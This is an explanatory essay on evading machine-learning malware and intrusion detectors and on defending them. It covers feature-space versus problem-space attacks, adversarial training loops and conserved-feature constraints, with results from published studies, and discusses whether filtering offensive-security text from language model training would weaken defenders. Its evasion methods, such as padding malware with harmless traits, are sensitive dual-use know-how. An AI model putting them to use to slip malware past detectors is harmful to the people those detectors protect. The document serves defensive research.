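# Whether malware and intrusion detectors that resist evasion must be built with the ability to generate attacks

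## How detectors are evaded and what it means to model the attacker

A malware detector examines files and flags the ones likely to do harm, such as spyware or ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. An intrusion detector flags suspicious activity. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined intrusion detection as watching what happens on a computer or network for signs that someone has broken its security rules or is about to. Network-based systems analyse traffic, usually at the boundary between networks. Host-based systems run on a single machine and monitor its logs, running processes and file changes.

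Attackers want to get past malware and intrusion detectors. If a detector catches a program, the attacker can change it and try again until some version passes. Defenders therefore want detectors that still catch the changed versions. Some researchers hold that to build one, the defender must first be able to produce the attacks, but others disagree. The disagreement also matters for proposals to train language models without any text on how to attack computers, because a model trained that way might be a poor defender.

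### What a detector computes

The oldest detectors rely on signatures. Someone confirms that a file is malicious and adds its fingerprint to a database, and the detector compares each new file with the database. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, point out that such a detector catches only what somebody has already collected. Collection can't keep up with the number of malicious files. The paper cites a figure from the antivirus company Kaspersky, whose products detected an average of 360,000 a day in 2020.

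Developers of learned detectors instead train a model on many known malicious and harmless files to tell the two apart, in the hope that it will also recognise malware nobody has catalogued. Network defenders have a similar choice. According to *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), signature systems raise few false alarms but miss unknown attacks, while systems that flag departures from normal traffic catch unknown attacks but often raise many false alarms.

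Most learned detectors work in three steps. Software extracts a list of numbers, called features, from the file. A model turns these features into a score, and the detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. Recent attack papers such as *PhantomCall* (2026), on Windows malware, start from the same scheme. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released data on 3.2 million files and a benchmark detector. Their software reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers, which cover things like the file's size, header entries, digital signature details and the presence of telltale strings. A model then computes the score by adding up the outputs of 500 decision trees. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless files were flagged, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious files in a test set newer than its training data.

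Suppose a company scans a million files a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 94% of malicious files, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, would catch about 94 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The share can be even lower in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operational environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts traced back to true attacks. Analysts who face a queue like that start to skim it or suppress whole classes of alert. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false alarm rate below 0.1%. A defender therefore can't deal with evasion simply by lowering the threshold until the detector catches the altered files again.

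A toy detector with five features makes the mechanics easier to follow:

score = 3a + 4b − 2c − 3d − 2e

Each letter stands for 1 if a program has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Trait a is "starts with the system", b is "encrypts many files", and c, d and e are harmless traits common in ordinary software. The detector flags any program that scores 4 or more. Ransomware with a and b scores 7, so the detector flags it. If the author adds c and d, the score drops to 7 − 2 − 3 = 2 and the program passes, although it encrypts as many files as before.

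The toy detector resembles a real one. Drebin, an Android malware detector that researchers have attacked and repaired for years, also computes a weighted sum of traits that are present or absent, as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) explains. Its list of traits is far longer and includes the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Training sets the weights. The toy's negative weights also make sense. If c appears mostly in ordinary software, a program with c is less likely to be malicious, as long as nobody adds c on purpose.

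### Evasion and the adaptive attacker

Adding c on purpose is an evasion attack. In NIST's standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), the attacker in an evasion attack changes only the sample that the model has to judge, not the training data or the model. A changed sample that passes the detector and still does its harm is an evasive variant. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of malicious samples the detector originally caught that get past it after the attack.

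How an attacker finds a variant depends on what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker, who has the toy's weights, can see at once that c and d will do. A black-box attacker, who can only submit files and see the verdicts, has to experiment, though NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against machine-learning classifiers in general. Many attackers fall between the two, and in security they commonly know which features the detector extracts but not what the model does with them. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and chooses changes in response to it. NIST wants new defences tested against adaptive attackers because many published defences withstood weak attacks but were then broken by stronger ones.

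Attackers can adapt without sophisticated methods. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these with simple tricks like cropping, masking or blurring images, without running an optimisation algorithm.

Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files found in the wild that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged a month or more later. Their own detector also did worse on these files. It scored a randomly chosen malicious file below a randomly chosen harmless one about 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test set, and 4.6% of the time when the malicious file came from this harder set. Some of these files were probably just new rather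 than evasive variants in the strict sense. Still, the results show that a detector that does very well on average can have weak spots, which an adaptive attacker would look for.

### Why changing the numbers is not changing the program

Attackers edit programs, documents and packets, which make up the problem space. The detector classifies lists of numbers, which make up the feature space. Much research on evasion has taken place entirely in the feature space. The researcher takes the list of numbers for a malicious file, computes which ones to change slightly, makes the changes, and records that the detector now returns "harmless".

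An attacker who can compute new feature values for an image can also produce that image, because the features are roughly its pixels. This doesn't hold for programs, because of what researchers call the inverse mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account. Here φ is the function that turns a program z into a list of numbers x, its features, so that φ(z) = x. For software, φ generally has no inverse. Many different programs share the same features, and some lists of features belong to no program, or to none that still does what the attacker wants. φ also isn't smooth, so the attacker can't use calculus to trace a desired change in the features back to a change in the code.

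On paper, the quickest way to get ransomware past the toy detector is to switch b from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 7 to 3. But b is "encrypts many files", which ransomware has to do. A feature like b, which an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function, is called a conserved feature. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 is easier but still takes work. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Android, the attacker has to put real code that produces the feature into the app. Network traffic is also hard to alter because its features depend on one another. For example, total bytes, number of packets and average packet size have to agree, so an attack that changes only one of them describes traffic that could never occur.

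Real edits also change features the attacker didn't mean to change. A variant of the toy malware that has b but not a scores 4, and adding c should lower its score to 2. But if the code that supplies c only works when it starts with the system, the edit also adds a. The score then rises to 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, and the detector still flags the program, now with a higher score. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants to move the features from x to x + δ, the edited program ends up at x + δ + η, where η is the side effect. The side effect can help or hurt the attacker, who generally can't work it out in advance.

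Two of their theorems relate attacks on real programs to attacks in the feature space. An attack on a real program can succeed only if some feature-space attack succeeds under the same limits. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can also make every permitted feature change through some valid edit, but for software that is rarely possible. Success rates in the feature space therefore overstate how often real attacks succeed, as *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, also observes. This inference holds only if the feature-space limits allow everything a real edit could do. A researcher who caps the number of features an attack may change, as some have, can rule out real attacks that change many.

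### Four conditions for a realistic attack

What makes an edit valid? Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions, and later work on both malware and network traffic has largely adopted them.

First, the attacker must have the changes available. The capability set contains the individual changes an attacker can make without breaking the malicious function, and the perturbation set contains all the variants of one sample that these changes can produce. In their attack on Android detectors, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, since removing any might have damaged the malware. If the attacker in the toy example can only add c, d and e, the capability set has three members and the perturbation set has eight, counting the original.

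The variant must also preserve the original's function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers run both through a set of tests and compare the results. For Windows programs, Ling and colleagues split this condition into three: the file must keep a valid format, still run, and still be malicious.

Plausibility is the least precise of the four. It means that an analyst who opens the file should not be able to tell that someone has doctored it, and a person usually has to check this.

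Finally, the changes must survive preprocessing, the automatic cleaning of the input before it reaches the model, such as the removal of code that never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an earlier Android attack that only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because a routine check for unused permissions could remove those entries.

All four restrict the attacker, so the defender can learn from them. A defender who knows that b cannot change, for example, knows something about every possible variant without having seen one.

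### Four degrees of modelling the attacker

Defenders differ in how much of this they build into a detector, and it helps to separate four degrees.

Some defenders don't model the attacker. They train on the malware they have and rely on new malware looking similar. The toy detector and the EMBER2024 benchmark are examples. Demontis and colleagues attribute the weakness to an assumption most learning algorithms share, that the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data. An attacker who reads the detector and responds to it violates that assumption.

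A defender can instead write down what the attacker is able to change. For the toy detector, the description might say that c, d and e can change freely from 0 to 1, while a and b stay at 1. The defender can use this description without producing any evasive variants. The lowest score the ransomware can reach is 7 − 2 − 3 − 2 = 0, which is under the threshold, so the detector can be evaded. This check takes one line for a weighted sum. It is much harder for 500 decision trees with features that change together, but the principle is the same.

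The next step up is to search. An attack generator takes a capability set and a detector and tries combinations until one gets through. For the toy it could simply try all eight:

| Traits added to the ransomware | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | flagged |
| c | 5 | flagged |
| d | 4 | flagged |
| e | 5 | flagged |
| c and d | 2 | passes |
| c and e | 3 | passes |
| d and e | 2 | passes |
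| c, d and e | 0 | passes |

Real capability sets are far too large for this, so generators need a strategy for choosing what to try next. McFadden and colleagues argue that the strategy should be kept separate from the capability set, and that much of the literature conflates the two. A new attack may beat an old one because it searches better, or only because it has more changes to choose from. Any strategy is also limited to the changes in its capability set. *Phantomware* (2026), which deals with the shortage of training data on new malware campaigns, states formally that for a given sample and a given set of changes, there may be no evasive variant. If the toy's attacker could add only one harmless trait, the possible scores would be 5, 4 and 5, and no generator could find a variant that evades the detector.

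An attacker can also invent changes that were not on the list. Suppose someone finds a way to encrypt files that the feature-extracting software does not register as b. The score falls to 3 and the ransomware passes without any change to c, d or e. A search over the old list would not have found this method, and the description was wrong to say that b could not change. Machines can already do some of this inventing. In the neighbouring field of vulnerability detection, *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) uses a language model instructed to try kinds of code change not yet on its list.

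The degrees overlap somewhat. Writing the description takes a fair amount of knowledge about attacks, since "b stays at 1" is a claim about how ransomware works, and a defender who has never studied any might get it wrong. But a defender can know that attackers pad programs with harmless traits and still be far from able to produce a working variant, and even further from inventing a new trick.

### The question and three answers

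The phrase "the ability to generate attacks" covers two different abilities. A fairly ordinary program can search over known changes once somebody has supplied the list, but inventing new changes takes offensive skill. A detector might need both abilities, only the search, or neither.

The answer matters for filtered models, which are language models whose developers removed hazardous content, in this case offensive security material, from the training data. In the procedure Anthropic describes, a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developers discard those above a threshold and train the model from scratch on the rest.

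The best-known experiments on filtering training data concern biology, not computer security. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. For security, an Effective Altruism Forum post, *on excluding dangerous information from training*, proposes filtering out examples of specific vulnerabilities and exploits, including every entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Defenders use the same catalogue to decide what to patch, so such a filter might also hurt them.

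On one of three competing views, robust detectors must be trained on generated attacks, a method known as adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues take this view, arguing that an attacker that learns how to evade detectors gives a better signal for hardening them than earlier attacks do. If this view is right, a filtered model that could neither write nor run an attack generator would be poorly equipped to harden detectors.

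Another view is that a description of the attacker's limits is enough. The defender specifies what the attacker can and can't change, then builds the detector to withstand every allowed change. On this view, a filtered model would need only the description, which a human expert might be able to supply.

The last view is that a detector can be built to resist evasion without using any attacks. Sometimes it comes with a certificate, which is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the verdict on a given file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that robustness should start with the choice of features, because an attacker can alter almost any feature that detectors commonly extract from a program's code just by padding the program with useless material. If that is right, filtering might barely reduce a model's ability to design detectors, although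 someone would still have to know which features padding can't change.

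## The view that robust detectors must be trained on generated attacks

Detectors are trained on malware that has already been caught, and adaptive attackers then change their malware in ways the training data did not cover. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) base their case for generated attacks on this imbalance. Defenders could wait for new variants, collect them and retrain, but retraining takes time and money, and attackers can exploit the outdated model in the meantime. The collected sample would also be skewed, because defenders are least likely to collect the variants that evade detectors best. On this view, defenders have to generate the next attacks before attackers do, and train on them.

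Supporters also point out that most defences against evasion have eventually failed. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, name adversarial training as the main exception, and McFadden and colleagues call it one of the few defences that have kept working in experiments.

### The objective and the retraining loop

Adversarial training tries to solve this problem:

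min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the detector, and θ is its adjustable settings, such as the five weights of the toy detector. Each training file x has a correct label y, malicious or harmless. Δ(x) is the perturbation set of x. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output for a file gets worse.

The part in square brackets represents the attacker's choice of the variant that gives the detector the highest loss. The defender then chooses θ to minimize that loss, averaged over the training files. Ordinary training has the same form without the "max". The training loops described below alter only malicious files, so a harmless file contributes its ordinary loss.

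The two parts depend on each other. When the defender changes θ, a different variant may become the worst one, so the defender has to alternate between attacking and retraining:

1. Train a detector on ordinary malicious and harmless files.
2. Run an attack generator on the malicious training files, with the current detector as its target.
3. Label every variant that got through as malicious and add it to the training set.
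4. Retrain the detector on everything collected so far. Keeping the variants from earlier rounds helps to prevent a new fix from reopening an old gap.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new detector. Stop when the generator finds little or nothing new, or when the budget runs out.
6. Attack the final detector with malicious files that played no part in training.

In practice, the attack generator approximates the maximum loss over possible attack variants, and it may miss the worst one. The training loss is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and a detector can look robust only because the generator searched badly.

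Retraining a detector on generated attacks can be useless if the defender stops too early. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) describes a neural network that generates evasive malware and reports a test in which both sides retrain. After five rounds of retraining on the network's output, five kinds of detector each caught all of it. The researchers then retrained the network against the updated detectors. Four of the five now caught less than 1% of the new output, and the other caught about 15%. Because the side that retrained last had the advantage, supporters want the defender to continue until the attacker can no longer produce malware that evades detection.

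### One round on the toy detector

The toy detector's weights are 3, 4, −2, −3 and −2, and its threshold is 4. Suppose the attack generator returns the ransomware with c and d added, which scores 2. The defender labels this variant malicious, adds it to the training set and retrains. The weights become 3, 4, −1, −2 and −2. The variant now scores 7 − 1 − 2 = 4, so the detector catches it.

The detector also catches the variant with c and e, although the generator never produced it. But two others still pass. In a second round the generator might return the variant with all three traits, and retraining might then move the weights to 3, 4, −1, −1 and −1:

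| Traits added to the ransomware | Original score | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| c | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| d | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| e | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| c and d | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| c and e | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| d and e | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| c, d and e | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Every variant now scores at least 4. But the detector would also flag a backup program that starts with the system, encrypts many files, and has c and d, because its score rises from 2 to 4 after one round. The backup program has the same five feature values as the ransomware variant, so no choice of weights could flag only the ransomware, and the defender would need better features.

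### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran this loop on a machine-learning component of a widely used commercial antivirus. The component classifies reports of what programs did while running in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious software. Each report includes the files the program opened, the Windows settings it changed and the commands it ran. The researchers collected reports on 26,200 Windows programs, about two thirds of them malware from three families.

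Before running any attacks, the researchers worked out which changes a real attacker could cause in a report. The attacker may add entries of any kind, because a program can always do something extra. The attacker may also replace most entries, for example by using a different file name, but not the system functions that the program calls, since replacing those could break it. The researchers ruled out removing entries because that would generally mean rewriting the source code.

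They then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an agent to combine the permitted changes. The original detector was 99% accurate on unaltered reports, but the agent got 73.8% of malicious reports past it with up to 1,000 changes each, and 80.2% with up to 2,000. Ten changes were often enough. After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, the success rates fell to 0% and 1.6%, and accuracy on unaltered reports was still about 99%.

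A detector trained this way might only have learned to recognize one particular agent's attacks. For the final test, the researchers therefore trained a new agent from scratch and used reports they had held back. This makes the result more convincing, but the new agent still chose from the same list of changes.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tried adversarial training in the feature space, the usual kind in image recognition. It barely helped, as the agent still succeeded 72.2% and 71.8% of the time. They conclude that a defender should train on all the changes a real attacker can make, and possibly only on those.

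Their paper also includes a theorem that a detector resists a given capability set with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker with those capabilities succeeds with probability 1 − p. This is close to a definition. To turn it into a guarantee, the defender would have to know that the trained agent is the best possible attacker, which reinforcement learning does not ensure.

Even a defender who accepts that detectors must train on attacks doesn't have to mass-produce working malware. In the experiment, producing each altered program and running it in the sandbox would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment. They edited the sandbox reports instead, which took about 45 hours, and checked on a handful of programs that the changes were possible without breaking the malware. Editing the reports can suffice because a defender, unlike an attacker, only needs to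 know how each permitted change would show up in the features.

### Whether one round is enough

Jurečková and colleagues compared one round of adversarial training with repeated rounds. They used three families of Windows malware, called Mokes, Strab and DCRat, and trained a separate random forest for each. A random forest is a detector that combines the votes of many decision trees. Their attack generator tries changes such as appending harmless content or renaming parts of the file until the detector passes it, and then undoes any changes that turn out to be unnecessary. The table gives the share of malicious files that got past the detector:

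| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of training on generated attacks nearly solved the evasion problem for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. The generator produced 155 new variants against DCRat detectors in each of three iterations, then found no more. Against Strab detectors, it produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and finally 1. The few attacks that still worked on Strab needed 3,118 queries on average, up from 31. Detection of unaltered files did not get worse.

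The drop from as high as 90% to between 0% and 1.89% is striking, but the experiment was small. Each family had 500 files, half of them harmless. The percentages fit test sets of roughly 50 malicious files, in which case 1.89% would be one file out of 53. Even if none of 50 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be around 5%. Jurečková and colleagues also chose these families because the attack worked well on them, so the starting figures are probably higher than they would be for malware in general.

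A bigger problem is that the same generator attacked the detector in both training and testing. The researchers describe the result as an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, but they showed this only for an attacker who uses that generator. *Phantomware* makes the same criticism of earlier evaluations of adversarial training, which also tested detectors on the attack used to train them.

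### Testing with a second attacker

McFadden and colleagues avoided this problem in part by using two attackers that alter Android malware by transplanting code from harmless apps. For the features used in the hardening experiment, the attackers could choose from 3,143 pieces of code, each with a known effect on those features.

One attacker, REPLICANT, is a reinforcement learning agent that picks each piece of code to add to a malicious app based on the app's current features. In its black-box form, it also decides when to submit the app to the detector and receives only the verdict. The agent trains on a substitute detector and then attacks the real one. Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, it got 78.8% of malicious apps through within 20 queries. When the researchers instead submitted finished variants that had fooled the substitute, only 43.3% got through. This supports the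 idea that a learned method of evading detectors is more useful than a collection of old evasions.

McFadden and colleagues hardened the detector with a white-box version of the agent, since a defender has full access to their own detector. This agent receives the detector's score after every addition and earns a reward proportional to the drop in that score. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new agent, kept every evasive variant it produced during training, and retrained the detector on those variants. With a fixed amount of training per round, the number of new variants fell sharply after five rounds, so they doubled the agents' training every five rounds.

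The other attacker was the greedy method from the Android work of Pierazzi and colleagues, which chooses the pieces of code that contribute most to lowering the score. McFadden and colleagues hardened seven detectors with each attacker and then attacked every hardened detector with both. The test malware came from the two years after the training data. Mean attack success rates were as follows:

| Attacker used in training | Success of the learned attacker | Success of the greedy attacker |
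|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the learned attacker protected detectors better against both attackers, including the greedy one, which they had never faced. In a related test, learned attackers succeeded 99.9% of the time against unhardened detectors.

The averages combine very different results for individual detectors. The random forest responded best to training on the learned attacker, with attack success rates of 1.9% and 3.7% afterward. After greedy training, the learned attacker still evaded the same type of detector 77.4% of the time, though the greedy attacker did so only 7.8% of the time. Greedy training did not help the linear detector, which the greedy attacker still evaded every time. HCC, a detector based on a neural network, remained weak even after training on the learned attacker. The greedy attacker then evaded it 51.2% of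 the time, slightly more than the 46.6% after greedy training.

The greedy attacker was new to the detector only in how it searched. It used the same pieces of code as in training, and success rates rose again when McFadden and colleagues gave attackers pieces that the training had left out.

Hardening made the detectors worse at ordinary detection, at least initially. In the first month after training, the mean F1 score fell from 80.4 to 74.8. F1 combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and 100 is perfect. One linear detector dropped from 78.7 to 60.8, while another neural network, DeepDrebin, stayed about the same. Greedy training lowered the mean less, to 77.3. Over three years, the detectors hardened on the learned attacker averaged higher than the originals, 29.5 against 26.7, but all of them had deteriorated badly by then. F1 alone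 doesn't show how much of the early loss came from false alarms.

Defenders have to update detectors with new malware as they age, and McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary updates weaken the hardening. Attack agents that had succeeded 0.1% of the time against hardened detectors succeeded 19.4% of the time after the detectors received monthly updates. Adding one round of generated attacks to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, and the resulting detectors caught unaltered malware nearly as well as those built with the best method they tried. The attack agents didn't adapt to the updates, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Still, the results suggest that a defender who trains on generated attacks has to keep generating them for as long as the detector is in use.

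### The role of variety

McFadden and colleagues attribute the learned attacker's better training material to variety. The greedy method has no randomness and keeps returning to the same few changes, so a detector can learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to other combinations. A reinforcement learning agent tries different changes as it learns, and the researchers kept every successful variant, so they trained the detector on many different versions of each malicious app. The explanation is plausible, but the two attackers also differ in other ways, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

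*Phantomware* provides more direct evidence, although on a slightly different task. Its experiments test whether a detector trained on only five samples of a malware family can recognise later ones. For the Vflooder family, the original detector caught one of ten new samples. After retraining on five variants from one attack, it caught all ten. After retraining on 49 variants from a different attack, it caught only four. The 49 variants were all much alike to the detector, so most of them added nothing new to its training.

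The same work offers an alternative to generating attacks. Many detectors convert each file into an internal list of numbers before classifying it. The Phantomware method shifts the lists for harmless files in the direction that separates malware from harmless software, then trains the detector to classify the results as malicious. The shifted lists do not correspond to actual programs. Training on fifty of them per family raised detection from 510 to 558 of 570 new samples, and in most families the method did about as well as training on real altered files.

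The false alarm rate, however, rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. At 8%, a company that scans a million files a day would get about 80,000 false alarms. Training on real altered files also raised the rate, to above 10% for three families. So a defender may be able to get useful variety without generating attacks, but both methods increased false alarms.

### Protection against a different kind of attack

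Training on varied attacks of one kind may not help against another kind. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and receives monthly updates. One of its two attacks, MalGuise, rearranges how control passes between parts of a program while preserving what the program does. The other changes the image's pixel values directly, without producing a program.

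MalGuise got 13% of malicious programs past the original detector. Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise cut this to 5.1%, with little loss of detection. When Li and colleagues altered the older training malware with MalGuise as well, the rate fell to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware dropped by 32 to 44 percentage points. Each monthly update also took 77 times as long as without any defence. The pixel attack succeeded every time against both versions, and training on the pixel attack gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

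Supporters of adversarial training can fairly reply that nobody can freely change every pixel and still have a working program, so the failure against the pixel attack is weaker evidence against their method. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had already advised training only on feasible changes. But that advice assumes that the defender knows every feasible change.

Another of Li and colleagues' results counts against the idea that training on attacks matters most. As a check, they ran MalGuise on MalConv, an older detector that reads a program's raw bytes, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. It had succeeded only 13% of the time against the image-based detector without any adversarial training. The two detectors differ in many ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the choice of detector seems to have made a bigger difference than the training did.

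### The wider argument for offensive AI

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about computer security as a whole. They say defenders long benefited from a shortage of skilled attackers. Tailoring an attack to one victim took expert work, so attackers concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools on everyone else. AI agents make tailored attacks cheap, so an agent that fails most of the time can still be profitable if it tries thousands of targets.

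Zhuo and colleagues also do not expect safeguards on AI models to prevent this, whether developers filter the training data or train models to refuse, because attackers can run and modify openly available models themselves. Defenders already pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Zhuo and colleagues want AI agents to do the same at scale, inside isolated and closely audited test networks.

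Most of this concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in legitimate software that let an attacker in. The case for offensive ability is fairly direct there, because an agent that exploits a flaw shows that the flaw is real and helps the defender decide what to repair first. Success is also easy to measure, which makes the skill suitable for reinforcement learning. Zhuo and colleagues answer the objection that attackers will find AI agents too unreliable by arguing that attackers benefited from phishing kits even though the kits were unreliable at first.

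Zhuo and colleagues say much less about detection. They point out that signatures and log monitoring work best against familiar attacks, whereas AI agents can vary their methods and behave like legitimate users. If so, defenders should expect more evasion, but it doesn't follow that they need an offensive agent to train a better detector. Zhuo and colleagues offer no experiments on that question, and they explicitly set aside defences that use AI to improve traditional security tasks. In their own plan, purely defensive agents handle detection and learn from the records of offensive ones.

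Finding and exploiting a new flaw also requires understanding how a particular piece of software works and how it can fail. REPLICANT works without that understanding. It starts with existing malware and picks additions from a list that other researchers compiled, guided only by the detector's response. So Zhuo and colleagues could be right that defenders need AI that can break into systems, even if builders of malware detectors need only a list of changes and a good search program.

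## The view that a description of the attacker's limits is enough

Attack generators that edit real malware are slow, partly because each variant must be tested to check that it still works. Some researchers think defenders don't need such a generator if they know what an attack must do to succeed, as ransomware must encrypt files. Defenders can then work out which lists of features an attacker could produce and train detectors on those lists, without building programs that have those features.

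*A Framework for Validating Models of Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on malicious PDFs. Researchers had long trained detectors on feature-space attacks, even though some of those attacks describe files that can't exist. Tong and colleagues thought it too strict to reject the attacks for that reason alone, since the purpose of modelling an attack is to build a better defence. They asked whether a detector trained on a feature-space attack resists real attacks as well as one trained on the real attacks.

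### Four detectors and a real attack

A PDF is a tree of objects. Below the root are pages, metadata and sometimes JavaScript code, which can attack the program that opens the file. A detector called SL2013 records, as 1 or 0, whether a file contains each of 6,087 common routes through this tree. The route /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. SL2013's successor, Hidost, merges routes that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 features. Its designers hoped that merging routes would make Hidost harder to evade.

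The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which looks at a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. PDFRate-R uses 135 of these measurements on a continuous scale, and PDFRate-B reduces each of them to 1 or 0.

For the real attack, Tong and colleagues chose EvadeML, a tool that edits actual PDFs. It makes random variants of a malicious file by deleting objects, inserting objects from harmless PDFs, or replacing the file's objects with harmless ones. A sandbox checks whether each variant still does harm, and the detector scores it. EvadeML then builds the next generation from the most promising variants, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants each. It uses the detector's scores but doesn't need to know how the detector computes them. Tong and colleagues considered EvadeML the most powerful attack available on PDF detectors, because nearly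 all the others only added harmless material.

The experiment used 40 malicious PDFs to generate attacks for training and another 100 for the final test. It measured evasion robustness, the share of those 100 files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive variant, so a higher figure is better for the defender.

### Training with and without the constraint

One set of detectors went through the retraining loop described in the previous section, with EvadeML as the attack generator. For SL2013, this took ten rounds and about six days on two servers, ending when EvadeML could no longer get any of the 40 files past the detector.

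For the other detectors, Tong and colleagues replaced EvadeML with a calculation. Given the features x_M of a malicious file, the simulated attacker looks for the list x that minimizes

f(x) + λ · c(x_M, x)

Here f(x) is the detector's score, and c(x_M, x) is the penalty for the changes, which in the basic version grows with the number of features changed. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives that penalty. It was 0.005 in most of the experiments, so the penalty counted for little. The search adjusts one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, then starts again from other points. It produces lists of numbers rather than PDFs.

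In the toy detector, ransomware with traits a and b scores 7. If changes carry almost no penalty, the simulated attacker removes a and b and adds c, d and e, which lowers the score to −7. The resulting program no longer starts with the system or encrypts anything. It has the features of an ordinary harmless program, but the defender will still label it malicious and train on it.

Tong and colleagues therefore added a constraint:

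x_i = x_M,i for every feature i in S

S is the set of conserved features. If S contains a and b, the simulated attacker can only add c, d and e. The search then ends at the variant that scores 0, which is the worst a real attacker could produce with those changes. If a defender can't identify any conserved features, S is empty and the method is the same as before.

### Results against EvadeML

The table gives evasion robustness for the three main comparisons:

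| Training | SL2013 | Hidost | PDFRate-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Real attacks by EvadeML | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Feature-space attacks, no constraint | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| Feature-space attacks, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% | not applicable |

Two of these figures vary slightly between versions of the paper: an earlier one gives 60% instead of 62%, and 99% instead of 98%.

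Hidost was easier to evade than SL2013, the detector it was meant to improve on. Plain feature-space training made both detectors much more robust, but still far less robust than training on real attacks did. Holding the conserved features fixed during training closed this gap for Hidost and most of it for SL2013. When Tong and colleagues also trained SL2013 on 4,496 artificial feature lists, each combining the features of a malicious and a harmless PDF, its robustness rose to 94%. With 100 test files, that can't be reliably distinguished from the 96% achieved by training on real attacks.

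The constraint did not apply to PDFRate-R because its features are continuous measurements, which an attacker can always change a little. A malicious file may need at least one script, but the attacker can add another. Training on unconstrained feature-space attacks was still enough for PDFRate-R, though it made detection of unaltered files slightly worse. On Android, however, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that retraining on unconstrained feature-space attacks did not strengthen detectors against real ones.

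Detectors trained with the constraint did about as well on unaltered files as the original detectors. SL2013 and Hidost had lost some accuracy after unconstrained training, particularly at the low false alarm rates where a real detector has to operate. Judging by the toy example, this was probably because some of the lists that the unconstrained search labelled malicious resembled harmless files.

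### A different attack reverses the ranking

Training on EvadeML looks at least as good as the alternative for SL2013 and nearly as good for Hidost, but these results come from tests that also used EvadeML. Tong and colleagues then attacked both detectors with MalGAN, a neural network that learns to add features common in harmless files to malicious files. MalGAN is given the list of features the detector uses, and it uses the detector's verdicts to learn how the detector classifies files.

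In most cases, the detectors trained on EvadeML's attacks fell to 0%. Those trained with conserved features stayed at 100%.

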